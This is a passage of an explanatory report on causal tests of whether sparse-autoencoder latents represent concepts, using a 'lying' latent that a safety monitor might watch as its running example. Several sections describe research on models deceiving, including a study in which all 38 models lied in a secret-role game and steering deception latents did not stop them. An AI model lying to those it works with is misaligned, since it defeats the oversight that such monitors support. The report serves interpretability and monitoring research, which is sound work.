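# Causal tests for whether a sparse dictionary latent carries a concept

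## Sparse dictionaries and the claim that a latent stands for a concept

A sparse dictionary is a trained network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few active parts, called latents, out of thousands or millions of possible ones. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers match latents with human concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, or deception. Most of these matches are based on observing that the latent is active on text where the concept appears. A stricter standard requires an experiment in which someone changes the latent while the model runs, and the match counts only if behaviour that depends on the concept also changes.

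The two standards can disagree about the same latent, which matters in practice. A safety team that monitors a "deception" latent to catch a model lying needs that latent to be related to the model's own lies, not only to stories about liars.

### From activations to latents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, often several thousand long, which later layers use and add to. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $h$.

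Individual coordinates of $h$ seldom have a clear meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from two hypotheses that would explain this: that models represent concepts as directions in the space of $h$, and that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If so, we should look for those directions, and a sparse dictionary is a way to learn them from a large sample of activations.

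The dictionary has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and $\sigma$ in the basic design is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Later designs use a learned threshold, or keep only the largest few values. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

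$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The number $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on this token. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, which has as many coordinates as $h$ and stays fixed after training. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i$, averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises error in the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero.

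Doubling $d_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves $\hat h$ unchanged, so an activation of 4 can't be interpreted without knowing the length of $d_i$. This report sets the length of every $d_i$ to 1, so $a_i$ is the length of the latent's contribution in the space of $h$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the same coefficient may not be an equally strong intervention in two dictionaries. Anyone who compares results across dictionaries has to check whether the interventions were equally strong.

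The reconstruction $\hat h$ never matches the activation $h$ exactly, and the difference, $e = h - \hat h$, is the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported an error of 1–15% of the variance for their dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. These are early figures, but no later design has eliminated $e$, and it matters for every experiment on a latent.

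A latent therefore has a reading side, its row in the encoder, and a writing side, its direction $d_i$ in the decoder. The training objective does not require the two to point the same way. We learn about the reading side by observing when the latent fires, whereas changing its activation shows how the model responds to more or less of $d_i$.

### How a latent comes by its concept

The running example is a latent that someone has matched to the concept "the speaker is lying", called the lying latent below. The researcher could have made this match in several ways. They may have run the model on texts with and without a lying speaker, and picked the latent whose mean activation differs most between the two sets. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for dictionaries, selects latents by this difference of means, then measures how well a simple classifier recovers the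 concept from one, two or five of them. Or the researcher may have searched for "lying" in a stored set of latent descriptions, which takes seconds. A second language model writes each description after looking at passages that activate the latent, and the description is scored on how well it predicts which new passages will activate it. Or the researcher may already have had a direction for lying from another source, and looked for the latent whose $d_i$ is closest to it.

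That other direction usually comes from a linear probe. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay frozen. It gives each activation a score

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

and reads a positive score as "lie". Training takes activations with known labels, $y=+1$ for lies and $y=-1$ for honest text, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the average of $\log(1+e^{-y\,s(h)})$ small. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a probe of this form separately at six depths of a model to detect falsehoods. A cheaper recipe subtracts the mean activation on honest text from the mean activation on lies and uses the difference as $w$.

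The property that $w$ detects depends on the examples used to train it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several probes with names like truth, honesty or deception. One was trained on the final token of simple true and false statements and can struggle in chat settings. Another was trained on the contrast between instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. A model can also have many such directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deceptive answers, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The claim that a latent points the same way as "the lying probe" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because there may be dozens of lying probes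 to choose from.

Probes can also take the latents' activations as input instead of $h$. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two inputs on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. On most datasets, probes on the latents detected deception about as well as probes on the raw activations or slightly worse, so the dictionary had kept the information about deception but had not made it easier to find.

Every method so far is a correlational criterion. Each one matches a latent to a concept using observed activations or directions alone, without intervening on the model.

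### Changing a latent while the model runs

In an intervention, the experimenter replaces $h$ at a chosen layer with an edited version $h'$, runs the rest of the model, and calculates the change in some output measure $m$, which is $m(h') - m(h)$. In their study of grammar, Marks and colleagues used the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is" after "The teacher" or "The teachers". For the lying latent, $m$ might be the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a witness lied.

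Suppose the experimenter wants latent $i$ to have the value $c$ instead of $a_i$. Set it to $c$, leave the other latents alone, decode, and put the reconstruction error back:

$$h' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j d_j + c\,d_i + e = h + (c-a_i)\,d_i$$

Every term except latent $i$'s cancels, so the edit is a step along $d_i$ whose length is the difference between the latent's old and new values.

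The named interventions differ only in where $c$ comes from. Zero-ablation sets $c=0$, and mean-ablation sets $c$ to the latent's average over some reference text; experimenters use both to test whether a behaviour depends on the latent. Clamping fixes $c$ at a chosen value whatever the input. Patching takes $c$ from a run of the model on another prompt. Karvonen and colleagues include a test that patches many latents at once. It copies their values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan. Some experimenters instead multiply the latent's own value by a factor, setting $c=\gamma a_i$. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does so for image models and *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) for models that control robots. Setting $\gamma=1$ changes nothing, and a negative $\gamma$ gives the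 latent a negative value, which a ReLU encoder could never produce.

Steering skips the question of the latent's current value and adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + s\,d_i$$

This is the same as setting $c = a_i + s$, so it belongs to the family too. Like clamping, it tests whether the latent is enough to cause a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also treats steering and both kinds of ablation as edits along one decoder direction with the error left in.

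A case with two coordinates shows how the edits differ. Let $h=(3,2)$, let the decoder bias be zero, and let the dictionary have three latents:

- $a_1=\text{ReLU}(h_1-0.75h_2-0.5)$, with $d_1=(1,0)$
- $a_2=\text{ReLU}(1.25h_2-0.5)$, with $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$
- $a_3=\text{ReLU}(-h_2-0.5)$, with $d_3=(0,-1)$

The encoder gives $a=(1,2,0)$, and the decoder gives $\hat h = 1\cdot(1,0)+2\cdot(0.6,0.8) = (2.2,\,1.6)$, with error $e=(0.8,\,0.4)$. Suppose latent 2 is the lying latent. If a probe for lying has $w=(0,1)$, its cosine similarity is 0.8 with $d_2$, 0 with $d_1$ and −1 with $d_3$, so a search by direction also selects latent 2. The table shows the effect of each edit on this token and on another token with $h=(1,0)$, where latent 2 is inactive.

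| Edit to latent 2 | Value $c$ | $h'$ from $(3,2)$, where $a_2=2$ | $h'$ from $(1,0)$, where $a_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | (1.8, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Mean-ablation, if the mean is 0.5 | 0.5 | (2.1, 0.8) | (1.3, 0.4) |
| Patching, if the other prompt gives 3 | 3 | (3.6, 2.8) | (2.8, 2.4) |
| Clamping at 5 | 5 | (4.8, 4.4) | (4, 4) |
| Steering with $s=3$ | $a_2+3$ | (4.8, 4.4) | (2.8, 2.4) |

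Clamping and steering have the same effect on the first token but not on the second, because clamping moves $h$ as far as needed to reach the target activation, while steering always moves it by the same amount. On a token where the latent is inactive, zero-ablation changes nothing, but mean-ablation changes $h$ by turning the latent on slightly. Latent 2 reads only the second coordinate but writes to both, so every edit to it also changes the first. If the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate, zero-ablation lowers the answer score from 3 to 1.8, even though the lying probe cannot detect any change in that coordinate.

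### Why the error stays in

Editing the latents, decoding them, and passing the result to the model would be simpler, but it would discard $e$ and add the effect of that loss to the measurement. In the worked case, zero-ablation would then give $(1,0)$ instead of $(1.8,0.4)$. The answer score would fall by 2.0, with 1.2 due to the latent and 0.8 due to discarding $e$. Setting $c=a_2$, which should change nothing, would still lower the score from 3 to 2.2. Although $e$ has only about 6% of the squared length of $h$, it would account for 40% of the measured effect of zero-ablation.

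The same problem occurs in real models. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors of their residual-stream dictionaries, the model's performance on their grammar tasks fell far below its normal level before any particular latent was tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend the edit that preserves the error, because errors spread over all dimensions would otherwise mix with the intended change. *From Activation to Intervention* gives the same reason for using this edit.

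Not every steering experiment restores $e$. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines steering as changing the latent and then decoding, without adding $e$ back. The results can still be valid, but the fair baseline is the model running on the unedited reconstruction, because the untouched model differs from the steered one in both the latent's value and the presence of $e$.

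Keeping $e$ guarantees that the experimenter changed only what was intended but, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out, not that the model would ever produce $h'$ on real text. Clamping a latent at several times its usual maximum may push the model into a state that its training did not prepare it for.

### Deciding which matches count

To measure how much of a list of concepts a dictionary contains, an evaluator pairs each concept with the latent that matches it best, then decides which matches count. The share of concepts whose matches count is the dictionary's coverage, so coverage depends on the decision rule as well as on the dictionary. Under a correlational criterion, the evaluator decides using only the activations, directions and descriptions already in hand. An interventional criterion requires that changing the latent also changes concept-dependent behaviour, meaning some output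 that ought to differ according to whether the concept is present.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues set out to show, for a handful of latents, both that the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active and that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour. For a long list of latents, the first, observational test takes much less work than the second, and researchers often do only the first.

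Guo and colleagues give a small case in which latents' statistical scores do not match their causal effects. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that scores latents on observed activations and outputs ranked one latent first, but zero-ablating it hardly changed the probability. Zero-ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as long as the first. They chose the example after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that a lower-ranked latent can have a larger effect, but not how often this happens.

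For the lying latent, the decision is harder still, because "the speaker is lying" covers more than one behaviour. The model may have to judge someone else, as when a user asks whether a witness lied in a statement that contradicts the evidence. Or the speaker may be the model itself, in a role where a false answer would help it. A latent could matter when the model judges the witness but not when it gives false answers itself, or the reverse. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and similarly cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

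*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception track or control a model's own lies. Models read the transcript of a party game in which they held a secret role and other players asked about their allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. In a public dictionary for Gemma, latents with machine-written labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the team turned deception-labelled latents up, and down as far as the tool allowed, but the model kept lying, though the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. The team calls the work preliminary, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and the results do not show whether the labels are wrong or the dictionary has no latent for this kind of lying. Either way, a list that accepted these latents as matches for deception because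 of their descriptions would not have helped an auditor tell whether the model was lying in the game.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selected latents by their effect on a model's answers rather than by their descriptions. It used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs and imitate what a component of the model computes. The prompts gave the model a secret key, and an answer that withheld the key counted as deceptive. The experimenters steered one latent at a time and classified it as a deception latent if the answer flipped, which gave them 112 deception latents. But a latent for passwords, or for refusing requests, might flip the same answer, so an interventional criterion this loose could select latents that have nothing to do with lying.

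## Information that is present and information that is used

The case for an interventional criterion is a short argument:

- A dictionary contains a concept only if one of its latents represents that concept for the model.
- A latent represents a concept for the model only if later computation uses the information that the latent carries.
- Observed activations do not show whether later computation uses that information.
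- Therefore, crediting a match takes an intervention.

A model "uses" a latent if its later layers respond to how much of $d_i$ the activation $h$ contains. The word "uses" is shorthand, since the dictionary is not part of the model.

### What representing a concept requires

Someone satisfied with correlational matches could argue that a latent can contain a concept without representing it in any demanding sense. *What are we talking about?*, an article on how neuroscience and neighbouring fields use the term "representation", describes uses ranging from a bare correlation between a stimulus and a neural response to an internal model of the world that works offline. On the weakest of these uses, a latent that fires on lies represents lying, and no further test is needed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends a modest, "operational" concept as good enough for engineering, where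 researchers need to describe, compare and manipulate a model's internal states. But it adds that anyone who wants to claim more must explain what representing something consists in and what determines a representation's content.

Whether a correlation between a latent and the input text is enough evidence depends on what the person reporting coverage wants to claim. A team that uses a latent to sort documents about fraud needs only that correlation. But reporting coverage as the share of the model's own concepts that a dictionary has recovered is a claim about the model, which the correlation isn't enough to support.

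The link between representing and using also has support in philosophy and neuroscience. *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on the account of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who stresses a representation's consumers, the parts of a system that use its content to guide further processing or action. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) has a similar condition, listing a characteristic effect on behaviour alongside correlation and a purpose that the behaviour serves. Penn Today's article about their work, *defining neural representation*, gives the example of a mouse whose neural state represents seeing a predator and may cause it to hide or run away.

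*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a neural network activation to represent a property. The activation must correlate with the property (information). The model must use that information to perform its task, which the paper takes to mean that the representation is a cause of behaviour (use). It must also be possible for the activation to be wrong about the property (misrepresentation). Clamping can produce misrepresentation. If an experimenter clamps the lying latent to a high value on an honest witness's statement, and the model then calls the witness a liar, the edited activation has misrepresented the text.

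These accounts require information as well as use, so an interventional criterion can't simply replace a correlational one. The secret-key experiment tested only for use, so password latents could pass. Information can also be present without being used. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tested models of that time against a list of criteria for having concepts, and found that they met several but failed those related to causality.

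### Concepts that no test happens to call on

In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed a version of the use condition under which a system represents a feature only relative to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation much less general, and so less useful as explanations.

Suppose the lying latent affects the model's output only when the model itself has a reason to lie, but the experimenter asks only about witnesses. Ablating the latent then doesn't change the output, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the latent doesn't carry the concept of lying. This is like concluding that someone has no concept of chess because nothing they did today involved it.

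I think the objection succeeds against one way of applying the criterion, but not against the criterion itself. One changed behaviour is enough to show that the model uses the latent, whereas an unchanged behaviour shows only that the model did not depend on the latent in that case. Experimenters who report a negative result should therefore list the behaviours they tried.

Negative results are more informative when the task can't be solved without the property being tested. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose subject–verb agreement as such a task and checked that the model could do it. The model must prefer "goes" to "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". A model that does this well must be using grammatical number somewhere. If removing one encoding of number then doesn't hurt its performance, the natural conclusion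 is that the model uses a different encoding.

That study used BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could recover almost all the information about grammatical number, but the interventions showed that BERT relies on separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, not the shared encoding the probe had found. Tasks of this kind are harder to write for deception, because a model could identify a witness's lie by detecting a contradiction, without anything like a concept of lying.

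### Removing a property to see whether the model misses it

That leaves the premise about observation. In neuroscience, the opposing view has a name. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that it is false. Lasri and colleagues put the relation more exactly for language models. Information must be extractable for a model to use it, because later layers cannot recover what an earlier layer has lost, but being extractable doesn't mean that the model uses it. (A linear probe that fails does not establish absence either, since the information could be there in a nonlinear form.)

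Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this point experimentally in *Amnesic Probing*. To find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words, they deleted a property from its activations and checked whether the predictions got worse.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations. For a property with two values, the probe has one weight vector $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: $h' = h - \dfrac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$.
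3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the edited activations to the layer that predicts words, and measure the accuracy.

Boxo and colleagues used the same kind of loop to count directions for deception. Here, the loop only prepares for the behavioural measurement in the last step.

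Deleting hundreds of directions could damage a model whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues added a control that removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the original result is no evidence that the model uses the property. A second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its output layer, to test whether losing the property caused the damage. The table shows their results for the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

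| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
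| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not track how much a property matters to the task. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09 in absolute value (p = 0.87). With only six properties, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, and the result depends on how we score the probe. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because guessing alone is 86% accurate. If we subtract the accuracy of guessing from each probe's accuracy and rank the properties again, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy rises to about 0.77.

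The individual cases are more convincing than the correlation. A probe beats guessing by about 26 points at identifying the start of a phrase, but removing that information doesn't lower word accuracy. For named entities, the probe beats guessing by only 7 points, yet removing the information lowers word accuracy by 11 points.

Even so, it would be too strong to conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries. In the table's results, the model could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. They also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. As the objection about untested behaviour implies, the negative result applies only to one task at one layer.

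### More precise removal

The dependency row is suspect because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage. Returning the correct labels restored word accuracy to only 74%, so the removal took out much more than dependency information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependency labels and the two part-of-speech properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, which by the method's own rule means there is no evidence that the model uses them. They then tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference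 between the mean activation for that label and the mean for the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and it provably removes all linear information about the property.

Mean projection and LEACE both passed the random-removal control every time. Removing dependency labels lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while random removal of the same size left it at about 94%. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to about 97%.

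So the claim that BERT uses syntax still held, but the estimated importance of syntax fell sharply. The estimated drop in accuracy from removing dependency labels went from 87 points to 15 or 7, depending on the method. Removing fine parts of speech now had the largest effect, a drop of 29 or 23 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not rerun the named-entity and phrase-boundary cases, partly because the data were not available, so the original comparison with probe accuracy has not been checked in the same way.

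Ablating one latent removes much less than either method does, but it still needs a control edit of equal size. Otherwise, a drop in performance could be due to the size of the edit alone.

### Why observations cannot fix the effect of an edit

Amnesic probing gives examples of information that is present but unused. Guo, Li and Chen prove in their October 2026 paper, the source of the earlier Turkish example, that in general a better statistic on more data can't distinguish used information from unused information without an intervention.

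A small case contains the main idea. Suppose we observe a model on two prompts, with activations $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and outputs 1 and 3. The rule "output equals the first coordinate" fits. So does

$$F_t(x) = x_1 + t\,x_2$$

for any number $t$, because the second coordinate is zero on both prompts. Now steer by one unit along the second coordinate. The output changes by $t$, which could be 0, 50 or −50, and nothing in the observations favours one over another.

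Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let $V$ be the span of all the differences between observed activations. If the average edit lies even partly outside $V$, then for every real number there is a response function that agrees with all the observations and gives the edit that average effect. Researchers calculate correlations, rank tests, differences of means and probe coefficients from these same observations, so none of them can determine even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model.

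In the paper's experiments, real steering edits almost always left the span. The experiments compared prompts in groups of at most 11 that shared the same task, answer and length, so each group spanned at most 10 dimensions out of thousands. The median steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside the span. This is partly because the groups were small, and the paper does not infer that natural text as a whole spans so few dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the span could fill the space, and the proof would no longer rule out an answer.

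Even with more data, however, a simple probe can still be wrong about the effect of an edit. Suppose activations have the form $H=(X,X)$, so the two coordinates are always equal, and the output is the second coordinate, $x_2$. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to the first coordinate raises the output by 1. But changing only the first coordinate has no effect on the output. If the second coordinate were a slightly noisy copy of the first, the observations would span the whole plane, but the slope would still be 1 and the edit would still do nothing. The lying latent may have the same problem if it merely rises and falls with a second direction that causes the answer.

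The missing ingredient is information about how the later layers respond, and anyone with access to the model's weights can compute it. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. For an edit $\Delta(H)$, Guo and colleagues define the *attribution* as its estimated effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

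One backward pass through the model per prompt gives a gradient that can be used for every latent in the dictionary, so the argument at the start of the section needs a small correction. Crediting a match requires evidence about what would happen if the latent changed, but the experimenter can get some of that evidence without making every change.

### Three reasons for the gap

The probes in this comparison predict the model's own output, the log-probability of the correct answer, whereas the lying probe predicts a label that a person supplied. The probe takes the latent's score $d_i^\top h$ at the prompt's final token, fits a slope, and multiplies it by the average change that the edit makes to that score. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho$. They show that its difference from the attribution always splits into three terms:

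$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual arises when the model's response is curved, so a straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's sensitivity at each prompt. An omitted-variable term arises when the probe's score correlates with something the edit does not change, as in the $(X,X)$ example. This term also covers edits at tokens the probe does not read. The edit–gradient covariance arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This can happen with ablation but not with steering, which applies the same edit to every prompt.

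Guo and colleagues give one toy example for each term. The last column of the table adds the exact average effect of making the full edit.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe implies | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $(X,X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

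The attribution is also an approximation. In the first row it is closer to the true value than the probe but still too small. In the last row the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be, because it is computed as if the slope at the starting point continued to zero. The three terms explain why a probe and a gradient disagree, but only a real edit can show which was closer.

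### The size of the gap in four models

Guo and colleagues made these measurements on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a public dictionary at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks have short, checkable answers, such as capital cities, antonyms and sums. For latents selected by their statistical method, they compared the attribution of steering at the final token with the probe's coefficient. The median ratio of attribution to coefficient was 4.6% on GPT-2, 3.2% on Gemma-2-2B, 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B and 3.2% on Llama, so the coefficients were typically more than twenty times too large as estimates of the effect. Simulated noise in the coefficients did not produce ratios this small. In 20,000 simulations per model, every simulated median was larger than the real one.

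They also steered latents with large probe coefficients by very small amounts, across 380 latent-task pairs. The attribution had the right sign every time and, in the median, was within about 0.1% of the measured effect. The probe coefficients were too large by factors of about 130 to 400. I would treat the attribution's accuracy mainly as a check on the calculation, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a vanishingly small edit, and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value.

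Zero-ablation is a harder test because the latent's own activation sets the size of the edit. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%.

The probe does worse than the 50% expected from guessing largely because it often predicts no effect, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. It reads only the final token, so when a latent fires earlier in the prompt but not on that token, ablating the latent leaves the probe's score unchanged. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30–37% of the selected latents had a negligible probe-implied change but a non-negligible attribution, nearly always for this reason. The below-chance result therefore doesn't imply that reversing the probe's answers would make it accurate.

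Guo and colleagues also report results for fairer probes, which average the latent's score over the whole prompt. These probes left at most 2% of the selected latents with no predicted effect, but the attribution was still only about 6–30% of what they implied, and the signs disagreed in 16–54% of cases.

The gradient predicted the sign of an ablation's effect more reliably than its size. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but at only 0.60 and 0.57 on the Gemma models.

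The choice of measure also changes which latents a researcher picks. Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten latents by different rules and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference of means, the rule *SAEBench* uses, in 24 of the 28. Attribution's advantage over the statistical method that had supplied the original candidates was not clear enough to rule out chance.

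Attribution measures how much the model uses a latent, not what information the latent carries, so a latent with a larger effect on the answer doesn't necessarily match a concept better. A latent that raises the probability of "Turkish" for reasons unrelated to languages would score just as well. The proof is general, but the measured gaps come from four open models of at most 9 billion parameters, on tasks unrelated to deception.

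### Where the gradient breaks down

A gradient describes the model at its current activation, so it becomes less informative as an edit moves further away. Guo and colleagues measured this by steering with displacements scaled to each latent's maximum observed activation. When the displacement equaled that maximum, the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4–24% of the statistically selected latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65–74%.

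The attribution's rankings also got worse as the steps grew. With steps of one standard deviation of the latent's score, it correctly identified the latent with the largest response per unit in all 28 combinations of model and task. With steps of one maximum activation, it did so in 16. At five times the maximum it did so in only 5, when random choice would get about 3. Experimenters who clamp a latent at several times its maximum are working in this range, so they can use gradients to shortlist latents for testing but not to replace the test.

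## Ablation as a test of whether a latent is needed

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a model uses a latent. If it does, removing the latent's contribution should damage the behaviour that depends on it. Zero-ablation also leaves the experimenter little to adjust. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares dictionaries for an image model, uses ablation because it has no strength to tune.

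### What a drop in behaviour shows

Suppose a model is given a witness statement and evidence that contradicts it, and assigns "yes, the witness lied" a probability of 0.9. An experimenter zero-ablates the lying latent and the probability falls to 0.4, while a control edit of the same length along another latent's direction leaves it at 0.9. This shows that on this prompt the model needed the latent's contribution to give its usual answer, given everything else in its activations.

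This result is narrower than "the model needs this latent to represent lying". The model might reach the answer without the latent on other prompts, and the latent might carry contradiction rather than lying. The result also covers only the behaviour the experimenter measured. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, ablating one French-specific latent in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French intact. A researcher who measured only comprehension would have found no effect, even though the model needs the latent to write French.

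When ablating a latent does not change behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because the latent may be irrelevant or may carry the concept and still fail the test.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The value that replaces the latent's activation affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for a latent that is inactive on most text, but less so for one that is moderately active even when the concept is absent, because zero is then lower than any activation ordinary text produces.

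*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts all such edits on one scale. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between two classes of input, and −1 reverses it. Suppose the lying latent averages 4 on lies and 1 on honest text, and the midpoint, 2.5, is a dose of 0. Setting the latent to 1 on a lie is then a dose of −1. If a tenth of the reference text consists of lies, mean-ablation sets the latent to 1.3, a dose of −0.8, while zero-ablation is a dose of about −1.7. Two researchers could ablate the same latent on the same prompts and report different effects because one of them changed its activation much more.

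Resampled ablation replaces a latent's activation with a value that the latent took elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two forms of it to check whether setting latents to zero was making their rankings unstable. One form draws a new value at every token, so it can turn an active latent off or an inactive one on. The other draws only nonzero values, and only at tokens where the latent already fires, so it changes how strongly the latent fires but not whether it fires. If the model's performance depends only on whether the latent fires, the second form would not reduce it.

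Zero-ablating an inactive latent leaves $h$ unchanged, so the experiment adds nothing to the observation that the latent was inactive. For this reason, ablating the deception-labelled Gemma latents in *The Secret Agenda* would have had no effect on most of the model's lies. Mean-ablation doesn't solve the problem, because it sets an inactive latent to its average activation, which is a weak form of steering. Reports of ablation results therefore need to include the number of tokens on which the latent fired.

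### Testing latents that stand for one word

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) applied zero-ablation to concepts much simpler than lying. The study searched 3.9 million latents from public dictionaries for six models to find ones that stand for a single word, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle". The dictionaries belong to three families, each with its own training recipe: GemmaScope (which the study groups with an older dictionary for GPT-2), LlamaScope and BatchTopK.

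For the ablations, Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one word's input vector than to any other's, leaving out latents that fired on fewer than five tokens of the test text. They zero-ablated each latent only where it fired and measured the change in the matching word's logit, the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. As a control, they ablated other latents from the same dictionary with similar activation strength.

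The study counted each layer of each model-and-dictionary pair as one condition. In 178 of 208 conditions, the word's logit fell significantly more than in the controls, after correction for the number of tests. The counts by family were 77 of 94 for GemmaScope, 42 of 50 for BatchTopK and 59 of 64 for LlamaScope. The table shows the seven pairs tested at nearly every layer.

| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Latents whose word stayed near its old rank |
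|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
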